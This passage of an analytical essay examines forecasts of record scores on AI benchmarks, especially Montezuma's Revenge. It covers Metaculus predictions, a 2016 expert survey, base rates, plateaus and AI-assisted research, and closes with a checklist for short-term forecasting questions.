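In another question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, forecasters predict the date when an AI will be able to learn the game in under half an hour. The question opened in January 2021 and can stay open until 2035. The community's median date has repeatedly moved later.

| Forecast seen in | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
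|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 58 | August 2024 | July 2025 | October 2026 |
| March 2025 | 60 | November 2024 | October 2025 | December 2026 |
| November 2025 | 62 | April 2025 | April 2026 | June 2027 |

Over these 11 months the median moved nine months later. It was never more than about eight months away.

Even a good forecast's median date must move later as time passes without the event, because each passing day rules out a possible date. If the event has the same chance of happening each month until it occurs, the median always stays (ln 2)/λ years away, where λ is the rate per year. A median that stays 7.5 months ahead corresponds to a rate of 1.1 per year, or a 67% chance of success within any 12 months.

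If the rate is unknown, the median date should move later by more than the time that passes, because each month without a success also suggests that the true rate is lower. Under the formula for an uncertain rate, with one imaginary success, the median wait equals the time already passed without a real one. Counting from when the question opened, the median would have been November 2028 in December 2024 and September 2030 in November 2025, a move of 22 months over 11 months. These dates are only an illustration because the starting date is arbitrary, but the community changed its forecast much less than this reasoning suggests.

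Old forecasts probably also played a part. In all three rows of the table, the lower quartile was already in the past, so at least a quarter of the community's probability was on dates that had passed without the event happening. Forecasters who entered a curve years ago and never updated it would produce this result. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, but there were only four new forecasters between December 2024 and November 2025, so the median shifted slowly.

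In November 2025, Metaculus's lower quartile was 26 April 2025 and its upper quartile was 14 June 2027. If about 35% of the probability was on dates that had already passed, removing those dates and scaling the remaining 65% up to 100% would move the median later, to the original forecast's 67.5th percentile. That percentile lay between April 2026 and June 2027, probably in early 2027.

Agents seemed far from meeting the target. Half an hour of play at normal speed is 108,000 frames. Even in October 2026, Wayfarer used about 1,850 times as many frames and still averaged slightly less than the human reference.

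By December 2026, the median dates of all three forecasts had passed, as had the upper quartile date of the December 2024 forecast. If no system has met the conditions, the outcome falls in the latest quarter of that forecast. This should happen a quarter of the time, so one such result would not be surprising. A median that keeps moving later is evidence of a bad forecast only if it does so for longer than the original probabilities allowed.

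### A better forecast from 2017

Forecasters did better when research on the game was busiest. In July 2017, Anthony (2017) asked on Metaculus, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* Ninety forecasters answered, more than twice as many as for either question about the record. When the question closed in August 2018, their estimate was June 2019.

The forecasters' estimated date was only five to eight months too late, depending on what counts as competency. RND beat the average human score without demonstrations in October 2018, two months after the question closed, and Go-Explore was reliably finishing the first level by January 2019.

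These forecasters correctly expected faster progress than the long plateau before RND would have suggested. In 2021, forecasters again expected a breakthrough within about two years, but they were wrong. One success and one failure are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, but they fit the clustering of records, since expecting rapid progress worked during the burst of 2018–19 but not after it ended.

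### What AI researchers expected in 2016

Machine learning researchers made a longer-term forecast about Atari in 2016 and were too pessimistic. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 responded. They asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, two of which concerned Atari.

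The first milestone was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) explains that respondents had to say when this would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Their median answers were a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human reference on all 57 standard games in March 2020.

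The size of the error depends on how one combines the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when a milestone would reach a given probability, and others how probable it would be by a given year. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which gave a median of 8.8 years from 2016, or about 2025. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) instead took the median of the curves' parameters, which gave late 2033. The milestone therefore came five years early by the first method and nearly 14 years early by the second.

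Both figures come from about 40 respondents, because each saw only some of the milestones. The two ways of asking also produced inconsistent answers. One group gave a 90% chance within 15 years, while the other gave 60% within 20 years.

Grace judged it more likely than not that Agent57's result was enough, but pointed out some ambiguities. Agent57 played only 57 of the hundreds of Atari games. However, Bellemare and colleagues had picked 50 of those 57 at random from 123 suitable games, so an agent that succeeds on them could probably learn most of the rest. The professional tester had practiced each game for only about two hours, and other people have published much higher scores on several of them.

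For Montezuma's Revenge, the result depends heavily on how strong the human opponent is. The milestone only required beating the tester, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* summarises it as beating the best human Atari players. Agent57 failed by that standard, because its average score was less than 1% of the human world record.

The second Atari milestone was to beat human novices at half of all Atari games after only 20 minutes of training. Asterisk gives the median forecast as 2021. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, an analysis from early 2023, found that nobody had done it yet. Researchers had expected it to come before the other milestone, which DeepMind had reached almost three years earlier.

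Attention from large labs probably explains part of the reversal. DeepMind built Agent57 specifically to pass the human reference on every game, but no leading lab seems to have made a comparable effort on the 20-minute task. According to a guess in the 2023 analysis, top labs would have had a 40–50% chance of meeting two of four unmet milestones by then, including this one, if they had tried a year earlier. Because the survey asked about feasibility, the second forecast may have been less wrong than it looks. Lack of effort wouldn't excuse a wrong forecast of a published record, because the record changes only if someone builds the agent.

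The researchers' forecasts were reasonable overall. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, they implied that 3.92 of the milestones would be met by January 2022, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7, and two were. In the later analysis, ten had been met by early 2023, compared with the nine implied by the forecasts. The forecasts' Brier score in that analysis was 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% would score 0.25 and a perfect forecaster would score 0. Making every forecast later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and making them all earlier by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29.

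Correctly forecasting when an agent would reach human-level play on every game would have helped little in forecasting the Montezuma's Revenge record. Agent57 reached that milestone about 14 months after Go-Explore set the record, with less than a quarter of Go-Explore's score on Montezuma's Revenge. A forecaster who had correctly predicted that an agent would reach the milestone by 2020 would still have needed to predict separately that nobody would beat 43,791 points for another six years.

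## What goes wrong when the forecast covers only months?

A new record on Montezuma's Revenge is so unlikely within a few months that the wording of a question can matter more than progress in the field. At the rate of the four records since June 2016, the chance of another is about 3% in the next month, 9% in three months and 17% in six. A disputed date or an overlooked paper could easily be as likely as a new record.

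### Which date counts

Go-Explore's results came out in stages over 27 months. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) announced the agent on Uber's website about two months before the paper appeared.

| Date | Publication | Mean score without domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2018 | Announcement on Uber's website | 35,410 |
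| January 2019 | Preprint of *Go-Explore* | 43,763 |
| April 2020 | Preprint of *First return, then explore* | 43,791 |
| February 2021 | The same paper in the journal *Nature* | 43,791 |

A question about the record on 31 December 2018 would have had two defensible answers: 35,410 if a company's announcement counts, and 11,540 if only a paper does. If only journal articles counted, Go-Explore would have been excluded until 2021.

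Many readers also objected to the test conditions in the announcement, because the agent had faced random waits but not sticky actions. On 3 December, Stanley and Clune added a note in which they asked whether an agent should have to cope with randomness during training or only in the final test. The January paper used sticky actions in the test, but for the two months before that, a strict judge could have rejected the score.

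The main series dates Go-Explore from its paper. Counting the announcement as a separate record would split one jump of 3.8 into jumps of 3.1 and 1.2 and lower the chance of no change over the next 12 months from 69% to 63%. GowU has a similar problem, because versions of its paper give different means.

Machine learning preprints follow a seasonal pattern, because researchers publish much of their work at a few large annual conferences and many post a preprint around the submission deadline. Prieto suspects that the number of new preprints over about six months depends more on this cycle than on underlying growth.

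Suppose that half of each year's results appear in the three months after the main deadlines. At the average rate of 0.38 records per year, the chance of a new record would be about 6% in each of those months and 2% in each of the other nine. This difference doesn't affect a full-year forecast, but a one-month forecast that uses the average of about 3% could be too low by a factor of two.

### Settling on the current record

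Forecasters often see several quiet months and conclude that nothing will happen before the deadline. Prieto wrote notes on the ten largest errors in the Metaculus tournament, and several of those errors follow this pattern.

One Metaculus question was about the best score on 14 June 2021 on COCO, a collection of photographs in which programs have to locate objects. Forecasting closed four months before that date. The middle half of the Metaculus prediction ran from 57.32 to 57.61, a forecast of almost no change. About a month after the question closed, a new paper beat the record, and the question resolved at 58.7. Prieto saw nothing unusual about the size of the improvement, given the benchmark's history.

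Another question concerned an index of image-classification performance on the same date. Early forecasts were close to the eventual value of 120.87, but they drifted down while no new results appeared. When the question closed, the median forecast was 115.47 and the upper quartile was only 117.09. Prieto guesses that forecasters read too much into the lack of news and left too little probability for a big jump. Forecasters made the same mistake on PASCAL-Context, a test that involves labeling every part of a photograph.

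Late papers alone don't explain these errors. Prieto checked whether the biggest surprises came from papers that appeared just before the resolution date, and none seemed to. The COCO forecast failed because its range was too narrow. Forecasters did better on the same benchmark with a 22-month horizon, when they expected a score between 60.9 and 66.2 and the result was 65.4.

Forecasters should not always expect a rise. No change was the right forecast for Montezuma's Revenge, and also for SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test included in the same tournament. The best SQuAD 2.0 score was 90.94 on all three dates that forecasters were asked about between June 2021 and February 2023, while the median forecast climbed from 90.74 to 91.85. A few months without a new record mean little on a benchmark where records are frequent, so forecasters need to find out whether that is true of theirs.

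### Records that nobody has noticed

A record can exist for months before it reaches a leaderboard or the person who writes a question. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues estimated how many records Papers with Code had missed when it was still the largest collection of results. They chose 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They then read 365 of the citing papers, chosen at random, and 14 reported a result that was the best at the time. At that rate, the full set would contain about 291 such papers. Papers with Code listed 95, or about a third.

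The estimate depends on only 14 papers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. The estimate also covers only image and language benchmarks. Records on a famous game are probably harder to miss, but the Atari literature has gaps too. A table of numbers would leave out RECODE's graphed scores on Pitfall!, which may have been the record for almost three years.

Even specialists may work from an old figure. The announcement of Go-Explore gave the best earlier average on Montezuma's Revenge as 11,347, but the paper two months later compared the agent with a score of 11,540.

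In the tournament's question about Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, the starting record implied by the description did not match the one on Papers with Code, according to Prieto's notes. The community prediction stayed below the Papers with Code record the whole time the question was open. The median of the final forecast was 83.34, and the answer was 84.30. Forecasters could have done better just by checking the leaderboard.

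Reporting lag can also lengthen the period that a question covers. Suppose someone writes a question about the next six months without knowing the results from the last three. If the person who resolves it searches thoroughly, any record from those nine months will look like a rise. For Montezuma's Revenge, that increases the chance of a "new" record from 17% to 24%. A forecaster who looks for recent papers before answering can find out whether the rise has already happened.

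A late search can cause the opposite error. If a paper appears in the last week and the question resolves the next day from a leaderboard, the question will probably resolve to the old record. Metaculus listed a resolution date of 22 March 2022 for its question about the record on 14 January, which left 67 days for overlooked results to surface. For its question about the record on 14 February 2023, the listed resolution date was that same day.

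The exact cutoff matters most when a record moves in large steps. The correct answer for Montezuma's Revenge was 43,791 at the end of February 2026 and more than four times as high a month later. A forecaster who expected GowU's score but thought the paper would take another month would have given a far too low answer for the end of March, despite being almost entirely right about the research.

### Three causes of a plateau

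Ott and colleagues give three possible reasons why a record stops rising. The scores may have reached the benchmark's ceiling, researchers may lack a better method, or they may have lost interest. All three produce the same flat line, but they lead to different forecasts.

Long plateaus that end suddenly are common. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 record histories from image and language benchmarks by shape. About 43% rose steadily, 35% rose early and then flattened, and 22% stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply. They included only histories with at least five entries over at least a year, which leaves out benchmarks that researchers quickly abandoned.

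A forecaster can't reliably tell from the shape alone whether a plateau will end. Ott and colleagues measure each improvement as a share of the total rise so far:

r = (new record − old record) / (latest record − first record)

As of February 2026, Go-Explore's jump made up 74% of the total rise in the record score on Montezuma's Revenge since 2013, and the benchmark seemed to have reached its limit. A month later, GowU accounted for 78% of the rise and Go-Explore's jump for only 16%, so the history now looks like a long stall followed by a breakthrough.

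Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a more formal test. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to distinguish and also near the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

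index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference. It shrinks as the number of test questions grows, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number so that very large tests don't dominate. For a test with 10,000 questions, a top score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 88%, SE is about 4.4 percentage points and the index is 0.82. If the fifth-best score were 80%, the index would be 0.02.

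By this measure, 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. The share was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old, though this trend could be due to chance. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference. The ranking of benchmarks was fairly stable under other settings, but many benchmarks changed category. When the researchers used the top three models instead of the top five, only 48% stayed in the same category.

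The index measures only how close the scores are, so scores of 12% and 10% give the same 0.82 as scores of 90% and 88%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a tight cluster of low scores does not mean that models have solved the task, and that it is often hard to tell such a cluster from a solved task because few benchmarks have a reliable estimate of the ceiling.

The formula works for percentages, so it doesn't apply directly to Montezuma's Revenge, but the idea behind it does. During the long plateau, the top scores were far apart: Go-Explore scored about three times as high as the best agents without resets. If many teams were being held back by the same limit, we would expect their scores to be closer together.

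| Cause of the plateau | Room left | Recent attempts | Likely example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | little | top scores almost equal | Freeway, where several agents score 34.0 |
| No method that works | a lot | many, stuck at the same point | Pitfall! before 2020, with scores of zero |
| Little interest | a lot | few that aim for the record | Montezuma's Revenge, 2019 to 2026 |

Stanley and Clune wrote in 2018 that no learning algorithm had scored above zero on Pitfall! without human demonstrations, despite considerable effort. On Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, GowU used two components that were available in 2018, RND's measure of novelty and the backward training method, and needed no more frames than Go-Explore. Its way of exploring with a population was an advance, but the components and computing power needed to try it had been available for years.

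The classification is less clear for agents that play without resets. Several strong teams tested such agents on Montezuma's Revenge between 2020 and 2023 and made little progress, so part of that plateau probably reflects real difficulty.

### A rate per unit of effort

A base rate in records per year combines two quantities:

records per year = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

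Suppose one serious attempt in four sets a record. Between four and five attempts a year would then produce about the rate of records seen before January 2019, and one attempt every two years would produce the rate seen since, so records could have become rarer without the game becoming any harder.

Reinforcement learning research as a whole didn't slow down. Researchers posted 3,375 preprints on the subject in the year to January 2022 and 7,202 in the two years to February 2023, according to Metaculus's tournament. None of them raised the record on Montezuma's Revenge, because most of the field was working on other problems.

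One popular alternative was to learn from less practice. Dorner found that researchers began to pay more attention to very small training budgets in 2019. In 2020, the trade-off between practice and median score visibly improved only at these budgets. The standard small-budget test, Atari 100k, allows an agent 100,000 decisions per game, or 400,000 frames, slightly less than two hours of play. Its 26 games don't include Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!, so a team can publish an excellent Atari result without running either.

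Montezuma's Revenge would be a poor fit for such a test anyway. Random play finds the first key so rarely that many agents would use up the test's frame budget before their first reward. GowU needed about 50,000 times that many frames.

Researchers can make progress without a new idea, just by working on a problem that has had little attention. According to Dorner, two of the 2019 results that looked like major advances in learning from little data essentially used Rainbow, an agent from 2017, with different settings. Researchers had not tuned it for that purpose before. If the same is true of hard exploration games, a single team that decides to work on one could set a record fairly quickly.

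Other researchers have tried to build one agent that works on almost any task. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) criticise the habit of tailoring algorithms to a particular benchmark. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they tested their agent on 118 tasks from four benchmarks, using the same settings throughout. Researchers with this goal would gain little from a large improvement on one game if it required settings that hurt the other 117 tasks.

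Effort is hard to forecast, but some of it is visible in advance. A forecaster can count recent papers that report a score on the game under the question's rules, and check whether the designers were trying to maximise that score. For example, Wayfarer's score on Montezuma's Revenge in October 2026 shows continued interest in the game but not in the unaided record, because its designers limited it to 200 million frames.

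### Whether AI-assisted research raises the rate

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, which could make attempts at record scores cheaper and more successful. The most detailed evidence on how much this speeds up research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

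Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

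The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

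The next table applies these multipliers to the rate of new records on Montezuma's Revenge. It shows the chance that the record doesn't change over 12 months, treating each rate as known.

| Speed-up | Average rate since June 2016 | Rate since January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 88% |
| 1.1 times | 66% | 87% |
| 1.4 times | 59% | 84% |
| 2 times | 47% | 78% |
| 2.9 times | 33% | 69% |

Doubling the rate makes a large difference, but so does the period used to calculate the starting rate. With the slower rate since 2019, even the highest multiplier only lowers the chance of no change to about what the longer average gives without any speed-up.

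METR's finding concerns how fast one company's language models improve, not how often researchers set records with game-playing agents, so it doesn't justify using any of these multipliers directly. Even a team that works twice as fast won't set a record on Montezuma's Revenge if it never works on the game.

A better argument for some increase is that Atari scores are automatic and easy to obtain, and AI systems are strongest on tasks with those features. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a separate, more open-ended METR test in which models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The article also gives choosing a research direction as an example of work that is hard to train models to do. An AI system may therefore be good at improving an exploration method once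 someone has picked the game and the goal, but much less useful in deciding whether the problem deserves attention.

If AI makes an attempt easy enough, though, weak interest may no longer prevent one. A student or hobbyist could ask an AI system to improve on GowU and let it run experiments. The cost of computing would still be an obstacle, since GowU needed billions of frames.

Nobody is known to have beaten GowU in the nine months since it appeared. The chance of such a gap is 75% if new records come at the average rate since 2016 and 56% if they come at twice that rate, so the gap is only slight evidence against a doubling.

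### Questions asked after a jump

People are more likely to ask about a benchmark when it has just been in the news. If they then estimate the rate of new records from recent years, they count the record that made them ask, so the estimate is too high.

Suppose records arrive at random at a true rate of λ per year, and a forecaster always looks back over T years from the moment of a new record. The period will contain λT other records on average, plus the one at the end. The estimated rate is then:

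(λT + 1)/T = λ + 1/T

When the true rate is 0.38, the average estimate is 0.71 over three years, nearly twice the true rate, and 0.48 over ten years. The simplest correction is to leave out the record that prompted the question. If GowU is the reason for asking about Montezuma's Revenge now, leaving it out raises the estimated chance of no change over the next year from 69% to 76%.

Estimates of the next jump's size have the same bias, because large jumps attract more attention than small ones. Including GowU raises the typical jump ratio on Montezuma's Revenge from 2.3 to 2.7.

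In February 2019, three records had fallen in the previous 12 months. A forecaster who expected that rate to continue would have put the chance of another record within a year at 95%. Leaving out Go-Explore would have lowered this only to 86%, and no record followed for seven years. Leaving it out removes the bias from the timing of the question, but the forecaster still can't tell that a burst of research is about to end.

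Records on this game tend to cluster, so leaving out the latest one can also make the estimate too low. A forecaster can reasonably calculate the forecast with and without that record and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

The two Metaculus questions about the record don't fit the simple pattern, since they opened two years after Go-Explore's score. But *Nature* published *First return, then explore* while the question about February 2023 was open, from 13 February to 14 April 2021. Some forecasters may have taken news of an old result as a sign of new progress.

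Selection also affects comparisons with other benchmarks. Ott and colleagues found that only about half of 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Question writers choose from the active half, so an average rate from past forecasting questions will be too high for a benchmark that researchers have mostly left alone.

### A checklist for short-term questions

When writing a question:

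1. State the rules for training and testing, including resets, frame limits, sticky actions and help written for a particular game. In the Metaculus tournament, the question about WikiText-103, a language-modeling test, had a restriction on training in its fine print. Papers with Code listed models that broke it, which confused forecasters.
2. Say whether an announcement, a preprint or a peer-reviewed paper counts, and use the date of its first version. Say which score counts if a later version changes it.
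3. Set a minimum rise, such as 5%, so that a small revision to an old score doesn't count as a new record.
4. Leave two or three months between the cutoff and the resolution date, and require a search of the literature as well as any leaderboard.
5. Ask separately whether the record will rise and how high it will go.

When answering one:

1. Search for papers that may already have beaten the record in the question, and look at their graphs as well as their tables.
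2. Check how much room is left and whether anyone is trying to use it.
3. Scale the base rate to the exact number of months, then calculate it again without the record that prompted the question.
4. Estimate the chance that the question resolves on a disputed or overlooked result. If that is 5% and the chance of a new record is 3%, reading the rules again will help more than refining the base rate.
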